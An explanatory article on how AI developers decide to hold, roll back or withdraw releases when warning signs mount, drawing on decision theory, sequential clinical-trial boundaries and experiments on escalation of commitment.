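# Stopping or withdrawing an AI release when warning signs mount

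## What it means to stop a release, and who decides

Stopping an AI release means holding back, reversing or withdrawing an AI system that a company is about to offer to users or already offers them. The system may be a new model, a new feature or a routine update to a chatbot. A warning signal is any evidence that a release may be failing or doing harm, such as a drop in a test score, a tester's report of odd answers, customer complaints or a newspaper report of an injury. Warning signals can reach the company before the launch, during it or long afterwards. A single signal is rarely enough to decide whether to stop. Some signals are false alarms, meaning that the release is in fact sound, and a company that stopped for every false alarm would release very little. But psychologists and management researchers have long worried that people who have launched something may keep going for too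 long after the signals turn bad. A limit fixed before the launch might make them stop sooner.

### One update, from first test to public use

After developers train an ordinary update to the model behind a chatbot, they check the new version before it replaces the old one. These checks differ between companies. The stages below follow the list in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

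Developers first run automated evaluations, which compare the new version's scores with the old one's on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding or conversation. A worse score is the warning sign. The engineers who trained the model see it before anyone else, and they can stop the release by not putting the version forward. They lose some days or weeks of work, but users are unaffected. These evaluations can miss problems because a test set covers only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

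Then experienced staff talk to the model. They often come away with an impression, such as that the tone is off or the model agrees too readily. These impressions are hard to quantify, and the testers usually cannot stop the release themselves. They report to whoever runs the launch, who has to weigh a colleague's unease against good scores, perhaps with a launch date already public.

Safety tests cover more serious risks, such as whether the model would help someone plan a cyberattack. Some are blocking evaluations, which a model must pass before the company releases it or uses it internally. For its most capable models, the company may also have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and when the company will stop. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger a stated response. The warning sign is then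 a score at or above a level the company chose beforehand, but the score can overstate or understate what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that a high score does not prove that a model has crossed a threshold. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Safety staff see these results first, but senior management usually makes the decision, because stopping at this stage means a missed launch and possibly weeks of extra work on safeguards.

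If the update passes the earlier checks, the company may run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Analysts compare how the two groups rate the answers and how much they use the product. The product team can easily end the test by switching the first group back. An A/B test is good at catching things that users dislike, but much worse at catching a fault that they enjoy or one that badly harms a few people while everyone else is content.

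The next step is the rollout, in which the new version is made available, usually to a growing share of users in stages. Software engineers were doing this before chatbots existed. They call the first small stage a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas, and Google's *Canarying Releases* explains how it limits failures. Suppose a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If every user gets it at once, 20% of all requests fail. If only 5% of the traffic goes to it, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, and the engineers still learn of the fault. They compare the new version's error rate with the old one's over the same period. If the gap grows too wide, the rollout software can pause and reverse the change automatically, or it can alert a human.

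It is hard to decide how wide a gap is too wide. Strict limits produce many false alarms, and loose ones let bad versions through. Google warns that operators may ignore or switch off a check that raises noisy alarms, and advises using perhaps no more than a dozen measures, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. The canary also has to run long enough, and at busy enough hours, for faults to appear, yet a company that releases daily cannot wait a week for each result. Faults in AI models can be harder to detect because monitoring software records a misleading or flattering answer as a success, whereas a failed request leaves an error code within seconds.

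After a launch, warning signs can reach a developer through many channels. OpenAI's include automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press. A developer's support agents, on-call engineers and lawyers may each receive a warning without knowing of one another. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends that each developer put one clearly named owner in charge of the response. Its suggested template is the security operations centre, a team that watches a company's computer systems around the clock.

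Stopping a release is most disruptive at this stage. Other companies may have built products on the model, and a shutdown can break those products and send customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues note that in some industries it could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. They expect this dependence to deepen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive tasks. So the evidence about a release is usually best when acting on it is most disruptive. Stopping early causes little disruption, but the people who want to do it have little evidence beyond a test result or a hunch.

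### Hold, rollback, withdrawal and pause

A hold means not starting a rollout, or not widening it, until some condition is met. Existing users keep the version they have. In a rollback, the company replaces a released version with the earlier one, which it can do quickly only if the earlier version still works. Engineers at Google Cloud, Google's computing-services business, say that no rollout is good without a rollback ready. They also explain that if a second product relies on a feature introduced in version 8, returning to version 7 breaks that product. They recommend that the second product wait until version 9 is out before using the feature, so that going back one version still leaves the feature in place. Small releases also help, because a version with few changes is easier to reverse than one with many.

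Withdrawal means taking a system or feature away from users, with or without a replacement. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the word more narrowly, as measures that keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Disabling a system that organisations already have, or getting it back from them, is a "recall". Under the Act, a company that switches off a product its customers already have has recalled it, though most people would say the company withdrew it.

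A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal use or release, and its effects depend on which of these stops. A company can pause the training of its next model without changing anything for users of its current one, or keep a model from the public while its own staff use it every day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections.

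A developer can take milder measures than a full stop. O'Brien and colleagues sort these by what the developer restricts: who may use the model, how often, which of its abilities are available and for what purposes, with shutdown last. A developer can combine these, for instance by cutting the number of requests that ordinary customers may send while leaving emergency services' access unchanged. These options make it easier to act early on weak evidence, but they also let a team that does not want to stop a release choose a smaller measure instead.

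Nearly all of this assumes that the model runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. The developer can later take down its download page, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, it cannot roll back all the existing copies or make users install a corrected version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such open-weight models, adds that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. The last chance to fully stop an open-weight release is therefore before publication.

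### Who has the authority to stop

Large developers have written down who may stop a release on safety grounds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI revised its safety framework, it explained that the group can advise approving a deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said this committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved.

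Several people may formally have the authority to stop a release, but the tester or support agent who first sees a warning sign can generally only report it to those above them. The executives who receive the report are often the ones who approved the launch. They also have to consider competitors, since, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind less careful rivals.

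One way around this is to let software act without human approval. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers where a failure would spread quickly, or where a company wants to be sure it keeps to a limit it has promised to observe. They would keep manual triggers for problems that no preset limit catches and for decisions that need careful thought. A gradual change in how a chatbot treats lonely or distressed users would need a manual trigger, so the decision would again be made by people with a stake in the launch.

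### Escalation of commitment and three remedies

Escalation of commitment means continuing a course of action after evidence that stopping would be better. People often blame it on sunk costs, which are money or effort that no later decision can recover. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on a feature and needs another $2 million to finish it. The company should finish the feature if it would earn $3 million but stop if it would earn $1 million, because the $10 million is gone either way. A manager who finishes the $1 million feature to avoid wasting the earlier spending is escalating commitment.

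Continuing a release despite bad news is not always escalation. A team may reasonably persist because the signal is probably a false alarm, because a repair would take an hour and a rollback a day, or because it wants one more week of a small, low-risk test. The outcome can't settle whether persisting was reasonable, since it also depends on luck. A better check is to ask what a competent outsider would do if they took over today with the same evidence and no part in the launch. The outsider would still count the customers and reputation that the company might lose by stopping, because those losses lie in the future, but would have no reason to count the embarrassment of the executive who championed the product.

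Whether "stopping would be better" depends on for whom. When a release earns money for the company but harms users, the company may continue because it correctly judges that this serves its own interests. Remedies for biased judgment will probably do little about that, because the problem is incentives. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company continued because of its incentives or because of biased judgment.

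A stopping rule is one of three remedies that researchers and companies have tried. It is a condition, fixed in advance, for stopping a project or release, such as "roll back if the new version's error rate is two percentage points above the old one's". The hope is that people will set a sensible limit while they have little invested and then keep to it. Either the company or an outside body, such as a regulator, may set the rule. A company's own rule is easier to loosen than an imposed one when it becomes hard to follow, and neither kind helps against a danger that its writers did not foresee.

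A time limit is a rule to stop, wait or review on a fixed date or after a fixed period. It doesn't require anyone to measure harm, so there is less to argue about when the time comes, but it ignores how serious the problem is. A company can combine a time limit with other conditions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. The staff on call have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas in most launches it falls on whoever wants to stop.

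The third remedy is to have someone who took no part in the launch decision decide whether to continue. An executive or board committee that approved the launch would not qualify, however senior. A new decision maker has no earlier choice to defend, but may know less about the product and be too ready to undo a predecessor's work.

### Where the evidence comes from

Decision theory can show when stopping is the right choice, given the probability of harm and the losses from stopping or going ahead, but launch teams seldom know those numbers. Controlled experiments give better evidence of how people actually behave. Researchers put people in charge of a failing project, randomly assign some of them a stopping rule or a time limit, and compare what the groups do. This makes cause and effect fairly clear, but the project is usually imaginary and nobody's career depends on it.

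Field studies follow actual loans, product projects and software releases, where decisions have real consequences. Comparing projects is difficult, however, because managers do not assign deadlines or replacements at random, and the projects that get them may already have been in worse shape. Companies' written commitments are useful for holding a developer to account, but they are poor evidence of what it will do when keeping them becomes expensive. Case reports from AI companies are the most directly relevant to AI releases, but there are few of them, and they were often written by the company concerned. They also over-represent launches that went publicly wrong, because cases where a team heeded a warning in time may never become public.

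## When stopping is the right decision in theory

Decision theory treats the choice between continuing and stopping as a comparison of expected costs. Suppose a release is either good or bad, and the team doesn't know which. Continuing a bad release costs H, for harm. Stopping a good one costs F, for false alarm, which covers the delay, the extra work and whatever good the release would have done. If p is the probability that the release is bad, continuing has an expected cost of p × H and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Stopping is cheaper when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

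p > F / (F + H).

A team can therefore be right to stop a release that is probably fine. If continuing a bad release does nine times as much harm as stopping a good one, the team should stop a release whenever the probability that it is bad is above 10%. The threshold is 50% only when the two mistakes are equally harmful. Someone who wants to be 95% sure before stopping is in effect treating a false alarm as 19 times as harmful as continuing a bad release. Much of the disagreement in practice is about what to count in H, the harm from continuing a bad release. A company that leaves out its users' injuries will set a higher threshold than a regulator who counts them.

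A sunk cost, however large, is the same whether the team continues or stops, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. Earlier work can still matter if it changes future costs. For example, a half-finished safeguard makes a repair cheaper, and the team should include that saving when it estimates the cost of the repair.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 10% of a company's releases are bad, and its testers flag 60% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones. If H is 4 and F is 1, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

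Out of 1,000 releases, 100 are bad and the testers flag 60 of them. They also flag 135 of the 900 good releases. Of the 195 flagged releases, 60 are bad, so a flag raises the probability that a release is bad from 10% to about 31%. This is above the threshold, so the team should stop. A team that always did so would stop 135 good releases to catch 60 bad ones, and its engineers might well conclude that the testers raise too many false alarms. But it would lose 295 units in total, 135 from the false alarms and 160 from the 40 bad releases that the testers missed, while a team that never stopped a release would lose 400.

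Now suppose a flagged release gets a good result in an A/B test. So do 80% of good releases, but also 70% of bad ones, because users often can't see a fault or may even enjoy it. Of the 60 bad releases that the testers flagged, 42 would get a good result, as would 108 of the 135 good ones. The probability that the release is bad is now 42 out of 150, or 28%, only slightly below the 31% before the A/B test, so the team should still stop.

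The flag deserves more weight than the A/B test, even though the test may have involved a million users and the flag may be one colleague's unease. Testers flag bad releases four times as often as good ones, while a good A/B result is almost as common for a bad release as for a good one. For a good result to lower the probability that the release is bad to 20%, it would have to occur for no more than 45% of bad releases. A popular measure can be very precise and still be weak evidence about the fault in question, so a team should ask how often the measure looks good when the release is bad.

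The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent once we know whether the release is good or bad. If the testers and users react to the same quality, such as a pleasant tone, the result changes. A real team would also have to estimate these rates from its past releases, few of which were clearly bad.

### The value of waiting for information

A team can also hold the release and find out more. Suppose that a targeted test takes a week, catches 90% of bad releases and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. Stopping all 195 flagged releases without testing them would lose 135 units, or 0.69 per release. If the team ran the test and followed the result, it would let through 6 bad releases, losing 24 units, and stop 13 or 14 good ones. This would reduce the loss to about 0.19 units per release, a saving of 0.5, so the hold is justified if a week's delay loses less than 0.5 units per release.

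The A/B test, in contrast, would not be worth waiting for. A good result leaves the probability at 28% and a bad one raises it to 40%, so the team should stop in either case. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proves more generally that assessing the damage has value only if some possible finding would change the decision. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI. The paper concerns AI agents whose plans break partway through a task, but the proof also applies to a launch team. The team can reasonably ask anyone who wants one more week of data which result would make them stop.

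Economists call the chance to invest later, without the obligation, a real option. It is most valuable when the future is uncertain and the investment is hard to undo. Suppose that a project costs 4 and will turn out to be worth either 3 or 5, with equal chances. Committing now earns nothing on average. A firm that can wait to learn the project's value will invest only if it is 5, and earns 0.5 on average. If the project will instead be worth 0 or 8, committing now still earns nothing on average, but waiting earns 2. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) proves that for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, more uncertainty about future AI raises the value of waiting and of running a small pilot, while the value of full deployment stays the same if its payoff rises in a straight line with AI progress. A pilot is better than waiting without one only when what the firm learns is worth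 more than the pilot costs.

A small rollout is a pilot of this kind, and it can be right to start one even when the probability of a bad release is too high for a full launch. Suppose that giving the flagged release to 5% of users does 5% of the harm, or 0.2 units if it is bad. At a probability of 31%, the expected harm is 0.06 units. If the team learns as much from the rollout as it would from the week-long test, its total expected loss is about 0.25 units, well below the 0.69 units from stopping at once. This works only if harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the team can reverse the rollout, and it actually does so when the results are bad. If even a 5% rollout of a bad version would do 2 units of harm, say by seriously injuring a few people, the expected loss rises to 0.81 units and the team should stop.

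*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) turns this reasoning into a schedule for releasing a new version in stages. Before the rollout, the team sets a budget for the largest total loss it will accept and decides what probability of exceeding that budget it will tolerate. After each stage, an algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and gives the new version to the largest group that keeps the risk within the tolerance, up to half of all users. If the budget has run out, nobody gets the new version. A team that tolerates a 5% risk over five equal stages can allow about 1% at each. The method also limits needless caution, because delaying good features harms a company that releases thousands of them a year. But the budget covers only the outcome that the team measures, so a fault that users enjoy would register as a gain and use up none of the budget.

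Developers can't do a small, reversible rollout of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copied weights. This is a strong reason to wait, but waiting can also do harm. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how soon attackers and defenders would each find a substitute for a system that its developer withheld. Under the assumed baseline rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year but only 50% of defenders would, so withholding the system would delay defenders more. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because publication also helps casual attackers and is irreversible. In the terms used above, F has to include the protection that people go without while they wait.

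The cost of changing course can also justify leaving a mildly faulty release alone. Tewari's paper on AI agents proves that if every revision has some minimum cost, and the plan was worth pursuing at the outset, the best policy includes a band of inaction, in which the agent keeps a slightly degraded plan that it would replace if revision were free. If the cost of the damage also grows at least as fast as the cost of repairing it, the agent should revise exactly when the damage crosses a threshold. Bragger (1998) describes a similar "zone of inaction" for investors, in which the best move is to postpone the decision until they know more. This differs from honouring sunk costs, though it may look the same, because a team can still avoid the cost of a rollback but can't recover the cost of development.

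### Repeated checks and sequential boundaries

A team that monitors a rollout usually checks it many times, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for 5% of sound releases if the team runs it once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that the rate rises to 14% if researchers run the test five times as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result. Five tests on separate data would give a rate of about 23%, but the rate is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data. The rate keeps rising with more tests and approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

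| Number of looks | False-alarm rate if each look uses the 5% level | Level each look needs for an overall rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The last column shows Pocock's remedy, a stricter significance level that is the same at every look. It requires researchers to decide beforehand how many times they will look. Pocock applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five analyses. At the fifth, the difference between the treatments was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter 1.58% level, and Pocock judged it interesting but inconclusive. Pocock also reports a survey of cancer trials at the time, in which 33 of 40 investigators had looked at interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

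Many trials now use O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, which are very strict at first and relax as data accumulate. Under the formula in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, with five equally spaced looks, the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, must be √5 (about 2.2) times as large at the first look as at the last. The stricter early threshold makes sense because early results rest on few patients and so vary more. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) shows that the last of five looks can then use a significance level of about 4%, close to the usual 5%.

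Correcting for repeated looks at the data adds little to the sample size. The protocol for a trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, sets significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three looks. This raised the planned number of patients from 546 to 560. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, uncorrected tests with four looks had a false-alarm rate above 11%. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries kept the rate near 5%, and with one interim look they raised the maximum sample by less than 4%.

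A team can't simply copy these boundaries into a rollout, because in medicine they mostly stop researchers from declaring a treatment better too soon. When H is much larger than F, the team should accept more false alarms, including early ones, rather than wait for overwhelming evidence of harm in the first week. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that every trial monitor safety and weigh any harm against the benefit so far. Their example is a trial of atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The trial ended early because tests showed serious rises in liver enzymes, after 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined.

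A significance level measures how often sound releases trigger the alarm, not the probability that a release is bad. To judge whether an alarm makes a bad release likely enough to justify stopping, the team also needs to know how common bad releases are and how often the check catches them.

### Bowen's argument about ambiguous evidence

Evidence about a real project is often ambiguous, and the management researcher Michael Bowen used this to question whether escalation of commitment is as common as psychologists believed. In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* (1987), he suggested that their studies may not have involved projects that had truly failed, and that people kept investing because the feedback was unclear. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* that bad news shows a project is failing only if the decision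 maker already had a credible standard to compare it with, and that without one there is no objective failure, so carrying on is not an error. They add that researchers had never explained how a project could be both "failing" and "uncertain".

Their main case is Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, it lost over $300 million, and other researchers had presented it as a textbook example of escalation. But William Bennett, the provincial premier behind the fair, told Radzicki and colleagues that the aims had been tourism, trade and lasting infrastructure. If so, an operating loss didn't show that the fair had failed. His account may be true, but a politician who had staked his career on the project would be likely to say this afterwards anyway.

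Some experimental evidence supports Bowen. In Bowen's study of 208 students, those who saw the feedback as clearly negative stopped investing, and those who found it ambiguous invested more. *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* (Hantula and Bragger, 1999) likewise found escalation after ambiguous feedback but not after clear feedback. In both studies, people invested less if they had a standard for judging the results.

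Continuing with a release can be the wrong decision even without proof that it has failed. In the worked example, the flagged release was probably good and nobody could have called it a failure, but continuing was still a mistake given the evidence and the stakes. Ambiguity also leaves more room for bias, because a team can read an unclear signal in whichever way suits it. If ambiguity alone explains why teams continue, the person who launched a project and a newcomer with the same evidence should be equally willing to continue. If the launcher is more willing, something else is influencing the decision, such as a need to justify the original choice.

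Bowen's argument is still a good warning about judging teams in hindsight. Staw (1981), whose work helped start this field, had asked whether escalation is a real pattern of error or just a label observers attach to decisions that turned out badly. In the worked example, about 5% of the releases that the testers did not flag are bad. A team that launches one of these bad releases has made no mistake, even if the press later finds a complaint that somebody ignored.

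### Should the team fix its rule in advance?

An unbiased team with nothing at stake would gain little from committing to a stopping rule before launch, because it could do what the rule required if that still looked best and something else if it didn't. The case for a fixed rule rests mainly on the suspicion that the team's judgement will be worse after the launch than before it.

A small bias can reverse the decision. Suppose that after a flag the team persuades itself that its testers flag 30% of good releases, when the true figure is 15%. The probability that the release is bad then appears to be 18%, below the threshold, so the team continues. Or suppose that it accepts the 31% probability but decides that the loss from stopping would be 2 units instead of 1. The threshold rises to 33%, and the team still continues. Either revision would sound reasonable. A team that wrote down its estimates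 before the launch would at least have to explain any changes.

In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) give another reason, which they call the "impossibility of proving failure". A team can show that a product works by making it work, but bad results, however many, can't show that it would never work with more time, another fix or different customers. They argue that the value of a small first step comes from being able to abandon it, so a firm that won't quit has overvalued the step. Managers at one technology company told them about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving. If a firm sets deadlines and milestones at the start, it can stop a project without having to prove that it is hopeless. Experimenters have since tested whether such limits help people to quit.

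The argument against fixed rules is that they can't account for what nobody foresaw. Adner and Levinthal accept that strict exit criteria waste discoveries, because they would end a product that fails with its intended customers even if it might suit others. They think preset limits work better for well-defined investments, such as a factory abroad, than for open-ended ones, such as a new technology. Most AI releases seem closer to the open-ended kind.

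Clinical researchers have settled on a compromise. Ciolino and colleagues advise trial teams to specify their analyses and thresholds beforehand but not to treat them as binding, and to have an independent board interpret the results alongside everything else it knows. A board with no stake in the drug can use unforeseen evidence with less risk of distorting it. A company without such a board could require staff to stop the release whenever it crosses the limit, while leaving them free to stop it earlier for unforeseen reasons. The company would then sometimes stop a release that new evidence had shown to be sound, but this is acceptable where H is large and F is small.

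## Experiments on why people continue a failing launch

Experimenters test whether launching a project worsens people's judgment of it by giving two groups the same bad news about a project that only one group chose.

### Staw's experiment

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, with 240 business school students. Each played an executive at a fictional company, Adams & Smith, whose earnings were falling. *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) describes the set-up in detail. Some students chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get $10 million for research and development, and explained their choice in writing. The others read that a predecessor had made the choice and had then died of a heart attack. Students were then randomly assigned to read that, five years later,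 the chosen division had done well or badly, and they divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

Students who had made the first choice and then saw it go badly put the most money into the original division. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the choice put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, into their division after bad results, and 46.0%, about $9 million, after good results. The pattern was weaker among students who had inherited the choice. Schmidt estimates that responsibility and bad results each had a medium-sized effect by the usual standards of psychology, while the extra effect of combining them was fairly small.

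A common explanation is self-justification, meaning that people put more money in because success would prove their first choice right. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students didn't have enough information to work out which division deserved the money. Someone could reasonably think that research takes more than five years to pay off, or that the weaker division needed help more. Either belief would make reinvesting reasonable, but neither explains why students who had made the first choice reinvested more than those who hadn't.

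### A launch with a right answer

In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin used a task in which stopping was clearly better. Participants worked for the Quality Valve Company, which could spend $2.5 million on machinery and launch an improved valve for controlling truck emissions. An analyst's report forecast the valve's market share, market growth and the main competitor's response. It estimated their importance to the valve's success at 70% for market share, 22% for the competitor's response and 8% for market growth. Some participants got a more favorable report than others, but all the reports were good enough that nearly everyone would launch.

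Two years later in the story, the valve's market share was far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The market had grown faster than expected, there was no news about the competitor, and the sales force was very happy with the launch. In a new forecast, continuing was worth much less than the guaranteed cash from dropping the valve and selling the equipment. Participants then chose whether to continue or withdraw. In an earlier study with the same case, all 20 academic experts who saw the financial figures for this second decision chose to stop.

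Participants in the high-involvement group had made the launch decision themselves. The company had put them in charge of the valve, and they had read that a success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. For the low-involvement group, the boss had made the decision. These participants had given their forecasts anonymously, spent the two years on another project and returned to help with the review. Both groups had studied the report and formed an opinion of the valve before the launch, so the researchers could compare the effects of having that opinion and of having made the decision.

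About two-thirds of the 142 participants were MBA students and the rest were mid-level managers. Biyalogorsky and colleagues left out 7 who chose not to launch and 5 in the low-involvement group whose forecasts suggested they wouldn't have launched either. Of the remaining 130 participants, 68 (52%) kept the failing valve.

Participants who continued a failing launch might have done so for three reasons. They might have understood the bad news but been reluctant to reverse their own decision, perhaps for fear of losing face. Making the decision might have distorted how they interpreted the news. Or their early optimism might have distorted their interpretation, whether or not they had made the decision.

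To tell these apart, Biyalogorsky and colleagues measured what participants believed at the launch and again at the review. They modelled the change in each belief with an equation, here in simpler notation:

F₂ = aN + bF₁ + cS₁

F₂ is a participant's updated rating of one factor, such as market share. N is the new information about that factor, F₁ is the participant's earlier rating of it, and S₁ is the participant's overall opinion of the project at launch. A sensible person weighs the new information and the earlier rating by how reliable each is, so a and b can both be above zero, but c should be zero. Suppose two managers expected the same market share, but one was more excited about the valve as a whole. When both learn the actual share, they should rate it the same. If general enthusiasm for the valve leads the excited manager to rate it higher, c is positive.

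The estimate of c was 0.72 for market share, 0.27 for market growth, and close to zero for the competitor's response, about which participants had learned nothing new. Participants also changed their minds about how much each factor mattered, although nothing in the second report gave them a reason to. For each point that their rating of a factor rose or fell on a nine-point scale, they raised or lowered its importance by about 2 points out of 100. A participant who was disappointed by the market share could therefore decide that market share mattered less. When participants formed a new overall opinion of the valve, they in effect counted their early optimism twice, once through their revised view of each factor and once directly.

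Biyalogorsky and colleagues found no clear sign that people who had made the launch decision updated their beliefs differently from people who hadn't. After controlling for those beliefs, they found that having made the launch decision had no statistically significant effect on the choice to continue (p = 0.12). They concluded that people kept the valve on the market more because of early optimism than because they were responsible for the launch.

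The evidence against responsibility is weaker than this suggests. The estimated effect of involvement fell only from 0.85 to 0.80 when the researchers allowed for beliefs, and an effect of 0.80 would more than double the odds of continuing. With only 39 people left in the low-involvement group, the study could easily have missed an effect of that size. The standard of proof was also uneven, because the p-value of 0.12 comes from a two-sided test, while the estimate of c for market share is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

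The evidence that optimism leads people to continue also has gaps. Participants reported their updated beliefs after they had decided, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice. The researchers varied how favorable the initial report was, but the more favorable version did not clearly make people more likely to continue.

Still, the study is fairly good evidence that someone can be biased in favour of a launch without having approved it. An engineer who praised a new model in early tests and then moved to another team may not judge later complaints about it neutrally. This matters when choosing a new decision maker, one of the remedies researchers have also tested on business decisions.

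### Nearly finished projects and novel products

People also seem more willing to continue when a project is nearly finished. In an experiment by Howard Garland (1990), which Schmidt describes, willingness to spend more on a risky project rose steadily as the project approached completion. But participants knew only how much the company had spent and what percentage of the work was done, so with no bad news and little left to pay for, continuing was sensible. Garland and two colleagues found the opposite in an oil-drilling experiment the same year, where willingness to pay for the next well fell steadily with each dry one. Spending rose in both experiments, but in the second, each dry well also gave participants evidence about the next well.

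In most projects, the money spent and the share of work completed rise together, so it is hard to tell which keeps people going. Conlon and Garland (1993) studied the influence of information about completion separately from that of money spent. Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe a similar "completion effect" in information technology projects, in which finishing the project replaces making money as the goal.

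A gradual rollout might produce the same feeling, because the job looks almost done when a new version has reached 90% of users. The reasoning that justifies finishing a half-built factory doesn't apply here, because a faulty version keeps doing harm for as long as people use it, and the harm still to come can be as large as ever.

Schmidt tested whether people are slower to give up on novel products. The 285 participants, business people from executive MBA programmes, made decisions at three stages of a new product at a fictional electronics company. Everyone saw the same sales, profits and market share, which looked worse at each stage. Schmidt varied whether participants were responsible for starting the project, how innovative the product was, and how credible the source of the information was.

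Participants were generally more willing to continue if they had started the project or if the product was highly innovative. Their commitment fell as the results got worse, but these two differences did not shrink as Schmidt had expected. Forecasts about novel products are less reliable, which is a reasonable argument for patience, but a much weaker one at the last stage, where participants saw actual market results. Later work by Schmidt and Roger Calantone, who supervised the dissertation, also found high commitment to failing innovative projects.

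The credibility of the source made no difference, which again surprised Schmidt. If release teams behave the same way, having a more respected colleague deliver the bad news may not help much. Novelty is probably the greater worry for AI companies, because people get excited about launching a feature that no competitor has, and they have little past experience to show them what normal trouble looks like.

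### The effect of a past mistake

A team's last mistake may affect its next decision. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) compared people who had wrongly continued a project with people who had wrongly stopped one. In the first study, 126 managers with product development experience decided whether to recommend launching an airbag sensor. The fictional company had already spent €15.68 million on the sensor, and launching it would cost another €3 million. The forecasts missed all three of the company's targets. For instance, forecast annual profit was €250,000, against a target of €500,000.

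Before deciding, the managers read about an earlier project, a brake sensor. About half, chosen at random, read that they had supported its launch and that it had failed. The others read that they had advised against the launch and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. Managers told they had wrongly stopped the brake sensor were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was small, and the past mistake, the managers' attitude to risk and their knowledge of the industry together explained only about 5% of the variation in their answers. There was no group without a past mistake, so the difference could mean that wrongly stopping made managers bolder, wrongly continuing made them more cautious, or both.

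In the second study, 176 managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They first approved a new adhesive, then decided whether to continue with a self-repairing concrete, worth $1.16 million, or sell the technology for $1.10 million. Whichever they chose, they were then told they had been wrong. When they returned to the adhesive, it was worth $1.17 million if they continued and $1.8 million in cash if they stopped. Even so, 64% recommended continuing. Managers who had wrongly stopped the concrete were again more willing to continue than those who had wrongly kept it going, by 0.7 points.

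The managers were grouped by their own choices, not at random. But one would expect those who had continued the concrete to be more persistent, and they were less willing to continue the adhesive. The lack of randomisation is therefore unlikely to have created the effect, and may have made it look smaller.

Nickel and colleagues suspected that regret was the explanation. Managers who expected to regret continuing were less willing to continue, and those who expected to regret stopping were more willing. But a past mistake did not clearly change either kind of expected regret among the managers as a whole, and seemed to do so only for certain personalities. For example, wrongly stopping made managers expect more regret about stopping again only if they were strongly focused on achieving gains. Results that appear only in a subgroup often fail to replicate, so the difference in behaviour is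 better established than the explanation.

If these results carry over to AI releases, a team that wrongly held a release because of a false alarm will be more inclined to go ahead at the next warning sign, even when the two releases have little in common. Some of this would be sensible if the same unreliable test had raised both alarms. In the experiments, however, what happened to a brake sensor gave managers almost no information about an airbag sensor. Past success may have a similar effect. In a 2003 experiment that Nickel and colleagues cite, people who had succeeded before took longer to leave a failing venture, particularly when the feedback was ambiguous.

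### Failed replications and mixed results

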